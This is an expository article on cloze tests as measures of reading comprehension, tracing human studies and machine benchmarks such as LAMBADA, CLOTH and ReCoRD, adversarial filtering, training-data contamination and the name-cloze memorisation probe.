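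Two researchers had readers think aloud while filling the blanks, which is a better way to find out what information they use. Sasaki (1996) gave eight learners of English a 294-word passage with every sixth word missing, and they filled most of the blanks using information in the same clause. Yamashita (2003) gave twelve readers a test with blanks chosen to depend on other sentences, and they most often used text outside the sentence containing the blank. Twenty people are a small sample, but the results fit the view that the dispute over scrambled sentences is partly about which words were missing.

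Gellert and Elbro (2013), in *Cloze tests may be quick, but are they dirty?*, took the idea furthest in their ten-minute test, in which each blank requires a link between neighbouring sentences. In one item, readers learn that their skin may become dry during a flight, and choose whether they should therefore bring water, ear plugs, medicine or cream on longer flights. All four are sensible things to take on a plane, so readers need the sentence about skin to choose cream.

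Among 204 Danish adults, cloze scores correlated at 0.84 with scores on a standard thirty-minute test that asks questions about a text, so the two tests share about 70% of their variation (0.84² ≈ 0.71). This is much better evidence than the early correlations, because vocabulary and skill at decoding written words explained only a small part of the correlation. The ability to understand single sentences could still explain it.

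The "deep" cloze test in Jensen and Elbro's *Clozing in on reading comprehension* (2022) is meant to require an understanding of the whole situation. In one passage, a woman is in a rush, her bag is in the car, and her ticket, keys and wallet are in her pocket. Her husband runs after her with something she would not have got very far without. The choices include a packed lunch and a shopping list, and the answer is her passport, though no sentence mentions a journey abroad. Among 83 adult students, the scores helped to predict performance on a conventional comprehension test even after allowing for sentence comprehension. Scores on a Spanish version by Salmerón and colleagues did not correlate significantly with a standardised test of inference, but they did predict scores on a comprehension test that the researchers had written.

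Choosing every blank by hand takes work. *Cloze testing for comprehension assessment* (2019) describes a compromise that combines mechanical deletion with deliberate selection of blanks and accepts any answer that fits. On 120 such tests taken by 2,926 Dutch secondary-school students, the method was as reliable and valid as standardised reading tests, and sometimes more so.

### From people to programs

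Suppose that reading takes only two skills, guessing a word from its neighbours and linking sentences together. Suppose also that a cloze test measures nothing but the guessing and a question-answering test nothing but the linking. The correlation between the two tests will then be

r = ρ × √(a × b)

ρ is the correlation between the two skills among the people tested, and *a* and *b* are the tests' reliabilities, meaning how closely scores on each test would correlate with scores on a second version of it. If all three are 0.9, r is 0.81. That is as high as the correlations with reading found by Oller and Conrad and by Hinofotis, even though the cloze test in this example does not measure linking at all.

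A high ρ is plausible for people, because schooling and years of reading improve both skills together. A person's good cloze score is then decent evidence that they can link sentences, even if the blanks don't require it. The same score is weaker evidence for a program, which can have one skill without the other. For example, the word distance baseline answers half of the CNN questions but can do nothing else with an article, while we would expect a person who got half of them right to be able to do more.

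This may also explain why the 2025 meta-analysis found no significant difference between mechanical and chosen deletion in how strongly the tests correlated with other abilities. If people's skills rise together, changing which skill a test measures will hardly change its correlations. The result is therefore compatible with the think-aloud studies, in which the choice of blanks changed what readers did.

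Researchers have to check whether a cloze result carries over even from one group of people to another. Špetla and Foltýnek warn against assuming that it does for readers of different ages, languages or levels of ability. Trace's 2020 study, *Clozing the gap*, compared 675 native speakers and 2,246 learners on 449 blanks from fifteen passages and found that the two groups performed in similar ways. Programs differ from both groups much more than the groups differ from each other.

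*Measuring text readability with machine comprehension* (Benzahra and Yvon, 2019) in effect repeated Taylor's original check with programs. People restore more words in easy texts than in hard ones, and Benzahra and Yvon expected programs to do the same. They removed words at random from news articles at several levels of difficulty and had language models guess them from the preceding text. One set consisted of *Guardian* articles that experts had rewritten for two lower levels of English. OpenAI's GPT-2, released that year, restored the exact word in 22% of the blanks at the easiest level, 21% at the middle one and 20% at the hardest. The differences were similar in size for smaller models.

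In another set, GPT-2 did do worse on the texts for the oldest pupils, scoring 13% at the two highest levels and 18% to 21% at the three lower ones. The models also saw only the words before each blank, and a fluent adult might not find the simplified *Guardian* articles much easier either. Still, Taylor's measure works because readers struggle with long sentences and rare words, and a program trained on millions of web pages won't necessarily struggle with the same things. Readers' scores also vary for reasons that don't apply to such a program. For example, Norwegian students with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, scored higher on the deep cloze test, but a program that can look back at every word doesn't have that limit.

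The choice of blanks therefore matters more for programs than for people, because a high score on easy blanks doesn't show whether a program has the skills those blanks don't test. The software that builds the news benchmark removes names because it can find them, without checking what a reader would need to restore them. The Children's Book Test picks its wrong answers at random from words of the right class. By contrast, a person writing an item about dry skin on a plane can offer both "water" and "cream" as choices, so that a reader who has noticed only the word "dry" will probably choose the wrong one.

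## What did later cloze tests change?

Gellert and Elbro chose every blank by hand, which is practical for a ten-minute test but not for the hundred thousand questions a neural network needs. Between 2016 and 2018, four groups of researchers looked for other ways to get better blanks for tests of computer programs.

### Who did What and the four baselines

A highlight often reuses the words of its own article, which helps a program that only matches words. For Who did What, Onishi and colleagues therefore took the query and the passage from two different news reports on the same events. Their software takes the first sentence of one report and deletes a person's name and any description attached to it, such as "Apple founder" in "Apple founder Steve Jobs". It then searches a newswire archive for another article from the same two weeks that names the deleted person. It rejects an article if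 any sentence shares more than 78% of its words with the query, or repeats the five words on either side of the blank. The candidates are the people named in the passage but not in the query, and there must be two to five of them.

In one question, President Eduardo Frei of Chile "will pass the mandate to XXX". The passage is mostly about General Augusto Pinochet, and the candidates are Pinochet, the British home secretary Jack Straw and the correct answer, Ricardo Lagos, whom the article calls president-elect. Someone who remembers Chilean politics could answer without the article, because the real names are shown.

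Onishi and colleagues also removed questions until four simple baselines did no better than random choice. They sorted the questions by which baselines got them right, which gives 2⁴ = 16 groups, from "none" to "all four". If T(C) is the number of questions in group C and α(C) is the share of them to keep, the software chooses the shares that

maximise N = Σ α(C) T(C), with each baseline right on at most k × N of the kept questions

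Here k is the random score, 32%. In words, it throws away as few questions as possible while bringing every baseline down to chance.

Suppose there are only two baselines and 100 questions, and random choice gets a third right. Both baselines are right on 30 questions, each is right alone on another 20, and both are wrong on the remaining 30, so each scores 50%. The best solution keeps the 70 questions that at most one baseline gets right, and 5 of the 30 that both get right. Each baseline is then right on 25 of 75 questions, the same rate as random choice.

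The real procedure removed 49.9% of the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Baseline | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First person named in the passage | 60 | 32 |
| Person named most often in the passage | 61 | 33 |
| Best fit in the blank, according to a five-word language model | 53 | 33 |
| Commonest surname in the archive | 43 | 32 |
| Random choice | 32 | 32 |

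The removal has a side effect. Adding up the columns, the four baselines together averaged 2.17 correct answers per question before it and 1.30 after it, so on the removed questions they averaged

(2.17 − 0.501 × 1.30) / 0.499 ≈ 3.0

The software mostly removed questions that the baselines agreed on and got right, because each removal lowered several scores at once. Removing questions that they agreed on and got wrong had no such benefit. As a result, when the first person named in an article is also the one named most often, that person is a worse guess than before, and a program could learn to avoid such people without seeing the query.

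People answered 84 of 100 sample questions correctly, and Onishi and colleagues blame most of the errors on the software that finds names and parses sentences. The readers built for the news questions did much worse than they had on CNN:

| Reader | Names in Who did What | CNN | Who did What | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive Reader | Codes | 63 | 53 | 10 |
| Bilinear reader | Codes | 73 | 64 | 9 |
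| Attention Sum Reader | Visible | 70 | 57 | 13 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | Visible | 74 | 57 | 17 |

Onishi and colleagues attribute the larger drops to the removal of questions that favour frequent names, since the last two readers add up a candidate's mentions. That is plausible, but those two readers were also given the actual names, while the other two were given codes. The bilinear reader gains almost 19 points on this benchmark when codes replace the names, so the visible names may account for much of the difference.

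Using two articles made word matching less effective. The best word-matching baseline, which combined the sliding window with a distance measure, scored 51%, 19 points above chance. Word distance scored about the same on CNN, where chance is only around 5%.

Removing four shortcuts left others in place. When Kaushik and Lipton trained the Gated-Attention Reader without the query, it still scored 52.2%, about 20 points above the baselines that Onishi's team had pushed down to chance. It may have learned to avoid the obvious person. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their programs memorised facts about particular people, which they take as support for hiding names as the CNN benchmark does. Their question-only result fits that suspicion, since it rose from 41.8% to 50.0% when they used a larger training set that Onishi's team had filtered less strictly, which offered more chances to learn who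 tends to do what.

### Passages that people can finish

Hill and colleagues measured on a sample how much the story helps people, but they kept the questions that people can answer without it. For LAMBADA, Paperno and colleagues used human readers to remove such passages. A test-taker has to supply the last word of a passage from an unpublished novel, with no list of candidates. In one passage, a couple talk about her pregnancy. She had been afraid of losing the baby, he says that he was scared too, and she reminds him that they hadn't exactly planned it. He replies:

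> Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a _____?

The word is "miscarriage". Without the conversation it could be almost anything.

To save money, Paperno and colleagues first dropped every passage whose last word was too easy for any of four language models, setting the limit at a probability of 0.00175. Two paid workers, one after the other, then had to guess the exact word from the whole passage. Finally, up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and a single correct guess ruled out the passage. About one in 25 passages survived, leaving 10,022.

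None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues then tested got even 1% right, while picking a capitalised word at random from the passage got 7.3%. Their LSTM got 21.9% on unfiltered passages from the same novels, so the models themselves were respectable. They acknowledge that standard language models were "bound to fail" on a set built by removing all the passages that were easy for similar models.

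The human filter also changed the sample. Two strangers rarely guess the same word unless the passage strongly suggests it, and the easiest way for a passage to do that is to use the word earlier. The missing word appears earlier in the passage in more than 80% of LAMBADA, compared with less than 15% of the passages given to the workers. Almost half of LAMBADA's missing words are names, and only 7.7% are verbs.

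In *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017) estimated that the answer is in the passage 83% of the time, so they treated LAMBADA as a reading test whose candidate answers are the words in the passage. They collected 1.8 million passages from other novels whose last word also appeared earlier in the passage, and used them to train reading models built for news questions. The Gated-Attention Reader, with a few added features such as each word's frequency, answered 49.0% of LAMBADA's questions correctly, although it could not answer the 17% whose answer is not in the passage.

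Much of the difficulty earlier models had with LAMBADA came from not limiting their guesses to words in the passage. When Chu and colleagues restricted an LSTM to those words, leaving out very common ones, its score rose from 0% to 9.2%. On unfiltered passages, the same restriction cut its score from 21.9% to 2.4%. Their best reader also got only 9.3% on unfiltered passages, because the missing word occurs earlier in just 14.1% of them. Choosing only from the passage's words can therefore help a program on LAMBADA while making it much worse as a general language model.

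LAMBADA includes only questions that two people had already answered correctly, so a fairer human score is the 86 out of 100 that a fresh reader in Chu's team got. On the same 100 questions, the program got 84% of those that only require keeping track of who is speaking. It got 38% of those that depend on difficult coreference, where the reader got 90%, and 21% of those that need outside knowledge, where the reader got 88%. So LAMBADA has unusually direct evidence that its answers depend on the passage, and a good number of its questions take more than choosing a likely name.

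### Blanks chosen by teachers

In *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2017) built a benchmark, CLOTH, from the carefully chosen blanks in English exams for Chinese middle and high schools. After they removed duplicates and faulty items, it had 7,131 passages and 99,433 questions. As in Taylor's tests, the blanks are in the passage itself, about fourteen to a passage, but each comes with four options.

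In one passage, a new secretary called Nancy comes to work early:

> She pushed the door open and found nobody there. "I am the _____ to arrive."

The options are *last*, *second*, *third* and *first*. All four are grammatical, so a reader has to notice that the office is empty to choose correctly. Later Nancy finds a bunch of something fresh on her desk, and the options are *keys*, *grapes*, *flowers* and *bananas*. Options picked at random, as in the Children's Book Test, would seldom include two fruits alongside *flowers*.

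People correctly answered 85.9% of a sample of 3,000 CLOTH questions. An attention-based reading model trained only on CLOTH got 48.7%. A language model trained on a billion words of other text got 69.5% when given one sentence at a time and 70.7% when given three.

Xie and colleagues then showed people only the sentence containing the blank, and people's score fell to 71.3%, almost the same as the language model's. They concluded that the model had practically solved the questions that depend on one sentence, and that its remaining errors came from ignoring the rest of the text. This comparison is better designed than most because it shows how well a program could score from a single sentence, which readers need to know before treating its score as evidence of comprehension.

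Little of CLOTH tests understanding of the wider text. Seeing the rest of the passage raised people's scores by 14.6 points. In the Children's Book Test, seeing twenty sentences of the story raised them more, by 29.6 points for missing names and 17.2 for missing nouns. Paid workers who labelled the 3,000 questions classed about a quarter as grammar, half as reasoning within a sentence, and only 22.4% as needing more than one sentence. Teachers write such exams to test command of English, including prepositions and tenses, which are hard for Chinese pupils but which a model trained on a billion English words has usually mastered.

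Xie and colleagues also tried to measure what the teachers contributed. A network trained and tested on randomly placed blanks got 81.5%, while the same kind of network got 48.4% on the teachers' blanks. This comparison exaggerates the teachers' contribution, because the researchers chose the wrong options for the random blanks by overall word frequency, regardless of grammar. Even a crude method could therefore reject some of them, such as a preposition where a noun belongs.

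### Back to CNN and the *Daily Mail*

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *ReCoRD*, returned to the two websites with a different aim. They wanted queries whose answers follow from the passage only with the help of common sense. In their design, the highlights move from the query to the passage:

1. Collect 170,000 articles, including 22,000 that Hermann and colleagues' script does not cover, for use mainly in the validation and test parts.
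2. Take the opening paragraphs and the highlights as the passage, about 170 tokens in all.
3. From the rest of the article, take sentences that share no three consecutive words with the passage and whose names all refer to something in it. Blank out one name. This gives 770,000 queries.
4. Train a strong reader of the time, the Stochastic Answer Network (SAN), on four-fifths of the questions and have it answer the remaining fifth. Repeat until it has answered them all, and drop the 68% that it gets right, which leaves 244,000.
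5. Give the rest to paid workers. Keep a training question if one worker answers it correctly, and a validation or test question only if two do.

The final set has 120,730 questions, under a sixth of those generated. One good question comes from a passage reporting that Daniela Hantuchova beat Venus Williams 6-2 5-7 6-2. The query, from later in the article, says that Hantuchova won the first set and "led the second 4-2 before X hit her stride". A reader has to see from the score that Williams came back to win the second set. Another query says that "X was jailed for four years after pleading guilty to burglary", and its passage is about a man who stole the keys to a Porsche. Zhang and colleagues count this as causal reasoning too, but a program could answer it because "stole" and "burglary" appear in the same kinds of story.

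In a hand-sorted sample of 100 questions, 75 needed common sense and only 3 were simple paraphrases. On the test questions, people gave exactly the right answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the best program, 39.8% for a retrained SAN and 18.6% for random choice. The human figure is inflated because it comes from a third worker answering questions that two others had already got right. Workers correctly answered only about half of the queries that came straight from the machine filter.

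Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, examined 50 ReCoRD questions and judged that 38% could be answered only by ruling out every other candidate, because the passage does not fully state the necessary information. With 50 questions the standard error is about 7 points, so the true share is probably between a quarter and a half. Ruling out candidates takes some understanding of the passage, but it depends more on knowledge of the world. This partly serves Zhang and colleagues' aim of testing common sense, but it makes ReCoRD a less clean test of reading.

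### The price of filtering

Keeping only the questions a program fails can leave a test made mostly of bad questions. Chen and colleagues sorted 100 CNN questions by hand, and their neural network missed 26 of them. Five of these were sound, and the other 21 contained coreference errors or were ambiguous or too hard for people. ReCoRD and LAMBADA needed human filters as well for this reason. Who did What had no human filter, although its software removed only questions that simple baselines could solve, not those that a strong reader could.

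A low program score on a filtered test is therefore weak evidence that the test requires comprehension. Onishi (2020), in *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension*, took the gap between people and programs on Who did What as a sign that its questions need deep understanding. But the filtering would have widened that gap whatever the remaining questions required, as long as people could answer them.

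Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, call selecting examples that current programs fail "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and name LAMBADA among the tests built this way. One of their objections is that such a test favors programs whose errors differ from those of the program used to build it. If two programs each miss 20 questions out of 100, with 5 misses in common, a test built from the first program's misses gives it 0% and the second 75%, though neither reads better.

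They also warn that the filter can remove questions that test skills the program already has but the task still needs. For example, paraphrases made up 41 of Chen's 100 CNN questions but only 3 of Zhang's 100 ReCoRD questions. A new reader that was bad at recognising paraphrases would lose very little on ReCoRD, so its score would not show the weakness.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured such effects with 18 language models and four existing benchmarks, none of them cloze tests. They used each model to filter the benchmarks. To do this, they trained many weak classifiers on the model's internal representations of the examples and removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples. Filtering with a stronger model made the test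 harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and the model used for filtering lost more accuracy than the others. When all scores are within about ten points of each other, a few lucky answers can change the ranking. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which the human labellers had disagreed, so part of the added difficulty came from questions without a clear answer, as in the CNN sample.

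This kind of difficulty also fades as models improve. According to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), ReCoRD was added in July 2019 to SuperGLUE, a collection of tests meant to be hard for the language models of the time. By 2020 a model called LUKE had scored 90.6% on ReCoRD, within a point of the human score, according to NLP-progress' *Common sense* page.

Filtering can still be useful. LAMBADA's last step removes passages that people can finish from one sentence, which ties the test to something researchers care about. A filter based on what people need in order to answer costs more than one based on what an earlier program got wrong, but it is much easier to defend.

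### Dropping the blanks

Other researchers stopped using cloze queries and paid people to write questions. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) called the large cloze sets "semi-synthetic" and unlike real comprehension questions. They also argued that a passage only suggests the answer to a cloze query, whereas it entails the answers to their own questions. This criticism is fair for the children's books but a little too harsh for the news highlights, many of which restate a sentence of the article. Trischler and colleagues gave similar reasons for creating NewsQA. They objected that cloze queries aren't phrased the way people ask questions, and they wanted to include some questions that the article doesn't answer, since recognising these is part of reading. Such questions make up 9.5% of NewsQA.

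Questions written by people can ask about much more than names. In SQuAD, the answer can be any stretch of text from a Wikipedia paragraph, with no list to choose from. Only about a third of the answers are names, and the rest include dates, numbers, common nouns and whole clauses. People scored 86.8 out of 100 on word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 51.0 for a conventional classifier and 20 for a sliding-window method. NewsQA reports a gap of about 20 points between people and the best program tested.

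People who write questions also make mistakes, and the checks miss some of them. In a sample of 50 NewsQA questions, Schlegel and colleagues found 16 whose expected answer was debatable. One asks where a person was killed on Friday. The expected answer is "Arkansas", though the article names the county. This question has the same defect as "militants raid village in X", which Hermann and colleagues' software generated without human help.

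Using questions written by people made the datasets much smaller, though by less than MCTest's price of a dollar a question would suggest. SQuAD has 107,785 questions on 536 articles, and NewsQA has 119,633 on 12,744, while the CNN/Daily Mail benchmark has almost 1.4 million on about 300,000. SQuAD's workers earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes to write up to five questions on a paragraph, so each paragraph cost about 60 cents. The 23,215 paragraphs therefore cost roughly $14,000, or 13 cents a question, before fees and the extra answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues collected for validation and testing. At the same rate, paying people to write as many questions as the news benchmark has would have cost about $180,000, and matching BookTest's 14 million storybook questions would have cost about $1.8 million.

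## What do large language models' scores on these tests show?

A large language model learns from a task very close to a cloze test, predicting each word of ordinary text from the words before it. If the model gives the actual next word a probability p, the penalty is −log p, and training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Some models, such as Google's BERT, instead restore words hidden in the middle of a sentence, which is even closer to a cloze test. Programs were rarely given cloze questions in 2015, but a modern language model has practised on billions of similar questions before anyone tests it.

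The 2015 LSTM learned in the same way from 5.5 million words of children's stories. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned from about eight million web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and upvoted. GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion adjustable values.

### Answering without practice questions

GPT-2 needs no training on storybook questions. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested it with the method that Hill and colleagues had used for their LSTM. As before, the answer is the candidate that makes the completed sentence most probable. The passage and the words before the blank are the same for every candidate, so the score of a candidate c comes down to two terms:

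score(c) = log p(c | text before the blank) + log p(words after the blank | text before the blank, c)

The second term matters because GPT-2 reads only from left to right. Take the fairy-tale query "They are very kind old ladies in their way, _____ the king", and suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability of the candidate | Probability of "the king" after it | Product |
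| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| said | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| remarked | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.00006 |
| sitting | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

The model's answer is "said". "Sitting" scores lower mainly because "the king" rarely follows it, and "remarked" scores lower only because people write it less often.

Researchers still use this method, with variations, to score GPT-3 and many later models on multiple-choice tests by the probability of each option. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens (words or pieces of words). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, mostly divides that sum by the number of tokens, so that long options do not score lower merely because of their length.

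### GPT-2 and the human score

Radford and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the storybook questions and on LAMBADA, the set of passages from novels with the last word missing.

| Model | Storybook nouns | Storybook names | LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best earlier program | 85.7 | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-2, 117 million values | 87.7 | 83.4 | 46.0 |
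| GPT-2, 345 million | 92.4 | 87.1 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2, 762 million | 93.5 | 88.0 | 60.1 |
| GPT-2, 1,542 million | 93.3 | 89.1 | 63.2 |

The storybook scores come from the validation questions instead of the test questions because Radford and colleagues found that one of the five test books, Rudyard Kipling's *The Jungle Book*, was in GPT-2's training text.

GPT-2's lead over the human score of 81.6% is partly due to the choice of books. The human score comes from the test questions, while GPT-2's comes from the validation questions, which seem to be easier. The LSTM's scores on names suggested this, and the ensemble that Bajgar and colleagues trained on BookTest (the "best earlier program" for the storybooks) scored higher on the validation questions than on the test questions, by 3.9 points on names and 2.0 on nouns.

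Radford and colleagues instead took their human scores from the BookTest study, and concluded that GPT-2 had closed most of the gap to human performance. But by the earlier estimate from that study, careful people would score only about 90% on names and 93% on nouns, almost exactly what GPT-2 scored. This estimate assumes that careful people also get right 95% of the questions the ensemble answers correctly. So by 2019 a model with no training on the questions was probably about as good at them as careful people.

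### The answers are in the training data

*The Jungle Book* was only one book out of five, but a year later the overlap with the training data was much larger. Brown and colleagues had intended to report GPT-3's score on the Children's Book Test, but dropped it after finding the test "almost entirely contained" in the training data.

They had tried to prevent this by using software to search the text before training for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, and to cut out the run along with 200 characters on each side. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining a model of that size would have cost too much. Since the storybooks are free to download, any large collection of web text is likely to include them.

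The harm from overlap with the training data depends on how the questions were made. Brown and colleagues also found that over 90% of the questions in SQuAD's second version overlapped with it. In the overlaps they examined, the training data contained the Wikipedia paragraph but not the questions and answers, so the model had gained only some background. In the cloze benchmarks, by contrast, the storybook query is the next sentence of the book and the highlights are on the same web page as the article, so a model that has memorised the source has memorised the answer. The articles and the question files, which include the answers, have been online since 2015 or earlier.

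Having a text in the training data is not the same as remembering it, though. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues compared the questions that shared a 13-word run with the training data and those that did not:

| Benchmark | Questions with overlap | Score on them | Questions without | Score on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCoRD | 6,110 | 90.3 | 3,890 | 88.2 |
| LAMBADA | 2,209 | 86.9 | 2,944 | 86.0 |

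The difference on LAMBADA could be due to chance. The 2.1-point difference on ReCoRD is more than three standard errors, too large to be due to chance, but it would move the overall score by only about one point. Brown and colleagues admit that the questions without overlap may be easier for some other reason, which would hide an effect of memory. They think this unlikely, because small models, which memorise much less, showed similar differences.

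(The LAMBADA figures have caused some confusion. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites them as showing that 57% of the test questions were in GPT-3's training data. In fact 57% is the share without overlap, and the share with overlap is 43%.)

### Blanks that test memory

Chang and Soni's group turned the problem around and used a cloze question to find out which books a model has memorised. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, call their method the *name cloze*. They took 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020, and from each they drew 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens containing one person's name and no other names. They blanked out the name and asked OpenAI's models for it. One item reads:

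> The door opened, and _____, dressed and hatted, entered with a cup of tea.

The missing name is Gerty, but nothing in the sentence indicates that. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got 0% right. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, gets 0.6%. A model that does much better must be using information from outside the passage.

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first *Harry Potter* book and 54% on *Anne of Green Gables*. It averaged 24.4% on the 91 novels published before 1923 and 2.0% on 95 novels in English from outside Britain and the United States. GPT-4 tended to score higher on books whose text appears more often online. For books published before 1928, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of Google results for ten-word strings from the book. A string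 from *Alice* returned 2,590 results on average, and one from *Anne of Green Gables* returned 279.

The name cloze probably measures familiarity with a book more than word-for-word memory of it. If a passage from *Alice* contains only one person's name, that name is usually Alice, so a model that recognises the book can answer without recalling the sentence. Chang and colleagues point out that this distinction matters little for spotting contaminated tests, because familiarity alone is enough to spoil a test. When they asked GPT-4 to date a 250-word passage, its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least.

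Later studies extended the method. *OWL* (2025) used name cloze questions in several languages and found the same split between famous titles, such as *Of Mice and Men*, and less prominent works. Accuracy was near zero for the less prominent works and for translations the models had not seen. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) went beyond names and blanked whatever word was most surprising in its context, such as "loam" in a sentence about a woman resting her head on the ground, so its method also works on passages that name nobody. These studies blank words that no reader could restore, whereas Taylor used words that readers could restore to measure how clear a text is.

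A storybook question and a name cloze question can look identical on the page. In the Children's Book Test the missing name occurs earlier in the passage, so a reader can work it out, and in the name cloze nobody can. But a model that remembers the book can answer both in the same way. If it recalls a share k of the missing names and gets a share r of the rest by reading, it scores

k + (1 − k) × r

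If r = 85% and k = 24%, which is GPT-4's average on old novels, the score is 89%, so memory adds about four points. For a book as familiar as *Alice*, it adds almost fifteen. The test set draws on only five books, so one such book could supply a fifth of the questions. That would raise the score by about three points, which is a large difference between two leading models.

### Where the scores stand, and who still uses the tests

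Adding parameters to language models stopped improving their scores some years ago on ReCoRD, the news test meant to require common sense. *GLaM* (2021), a study of Google models of different sizes, reports zero-shot scores, meaning that the models were given no examples of the task. The human score for ReCoRD comes from the test's creators, and the one for LAMBADA comes from a single reader who answered 100 questions for Chu's team.

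| Model | ReCoRD | LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 billion values | 71.6 | 37.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.7 | 60.1 |
| 8 billion | 89.2 | 69.3 |
| 137 billion | 90.3 | 70.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 90.2 | 76.2 |
| People | 91.3 | 86 |

Increasing model size from 8 to 137 billion parameters raised the ReCoRD score by 1.1 points. LAMBADA scores had more room to improve, but much of the gap came from the test's format. Nothing in the input indicates that the missing word ends the sentence, so a language model often predicts a word that would continue it. Radford and colleagues found that this caused most of GPT-2's errors, and a filter that banned very common words raised its score from 52.7% to 63.2%. When Brown and colleagues first gave GPT-3 a few solved examples, each with a visible blank at the end, its score rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, the same as the human reader's.

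A LAMBADA score therefore means little unless one knows how it was measured. *Multitask Prompted Training* reports that the model T0 scored 27.8% on the official questions in a fill-in-the-blank format and 40.5% on OpenAI's version of the questions. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports over 80% for a new kind of network, but this score measures only how often the network predicts the last piece of the missing word. If a model's vocabulary splits "miscarriage" into "mis", "carri" and "age", the model is given the first two pieces and has only to add "age". The paper warns that this is not the standard score.

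The tests are now used mostly to compare designs for small models, whose scores still have room to differ. *MoEUT* (2024) compared a new design with an ordinary one, each with 44 million parameters, and they scored 81.1% and 81.3% on the Children's Book Test. The paper reports one figure per model for the whole test, which may include the easier questions on verbs and prepositions. The same two models scored 23.2% and 21.9% on LAMBADA. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) uses both tests for a similar purpose. *CART* (2026) runs LAMBADA through the LM Evaluation Harness, a free software package that gives models many standard tests, and compares its small models with the smallest GPT-2, which scored 46%. Its models score well below that, which the paper attributes mostly to their smaller amount of training text.

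The storybooks have also been used as training text. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about 100 million words, which is closer to what a child hears than to what a commercial model is trained on. *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023) lists 5.55 million words from the Children's Book Test, 6% of the total, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that the organisers took the books and left out the questions. By 2025 the test was no longer listed as a training source, and it is not among the challenge's sixteen evaluation tasks.

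None of these benchmarks can distinguish today's leading models. The small differences that remain near the top reflect faulty questions, memorization and the scoring method as much as ability. The findings of 2016 to 2018 about weak models, such as the LSTM's failure to use the twenty context sentences, are not evidence about current models, because they come from networks with a few million parameters that had seen little text. What those studies found about the questions still applies, because it doesn't depend on the model being tested. For example, the words next to the blank are usually enough to identify a missing preposition, and a single sentence of the article is enough to answer most of the news questions.

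### Does predicting words well require understanding?

Radford and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that learning to predict text amounts to comprehension, or can at least lead to it. Any question with an answer can be written as a text that ends with the answer. Predicting the answer is then part of predicting the text, so a model that predicted every word as well as possible would also answer every such question as well as possible. To give "Baxter" the right probability in the story about Esther, a model has to keep track of who warned her about Mr. Cropper, and no shortcut would get all questions of that kind right.

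Many researchers assume that the cloze tests they use measure understanding. *On DeepSeekMoE* describes LAMBADA as "requiring understanding of broad discourse context", and *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) lists it as a test of "cloze-style language understanding".

The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but no model is one, and training only weakly pushes models to predict the hard words. Suppose one word in 200 depends on following the story, and a model that learns to follow it raises the probability of such words from 0.1 to 0.8. The penalty on each of them falls by log 8, about 2.1, but the average over all words falls by only 0.01. On Wikipedia articles, the average penalty was 0.47 lower for the largest GPT-2 than for the smallest. A model can therefore improve for a long time by getting better at predicting the other words. In 2015, Hill and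 colleagues made the same complaint about average scores, and Brown and colleagues list among GPT-3's limitations that its training "weights every token equally", whether or not the word matters.

The opposing position is that a test in the same format as a model's training can't show what the model has learned, because anything that improves word prediction improves the score. Better grammar, a larger stock of phrases, memory of the book and a grasp of the plot all make the right word more probable, and separating their effects requires a different task.

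The early models did much worse on other reading tasks than on cloze questions. GPT-2 matched careful people on the children's book questions, but on CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers, compared with 89 for people. Radford and colleagues noticed that it often answered a "who" question with some name from the passage. When they had it summarise CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, it scored 21.4 for overlap with the journalists' highlights, barely more than the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random. It also mixed up details such as how many cars were in a crash. GPT-3 matched the human reader on LAMBADA but got 46.8% on the high-school part of RACE, a set of four-choice questions from English exams.

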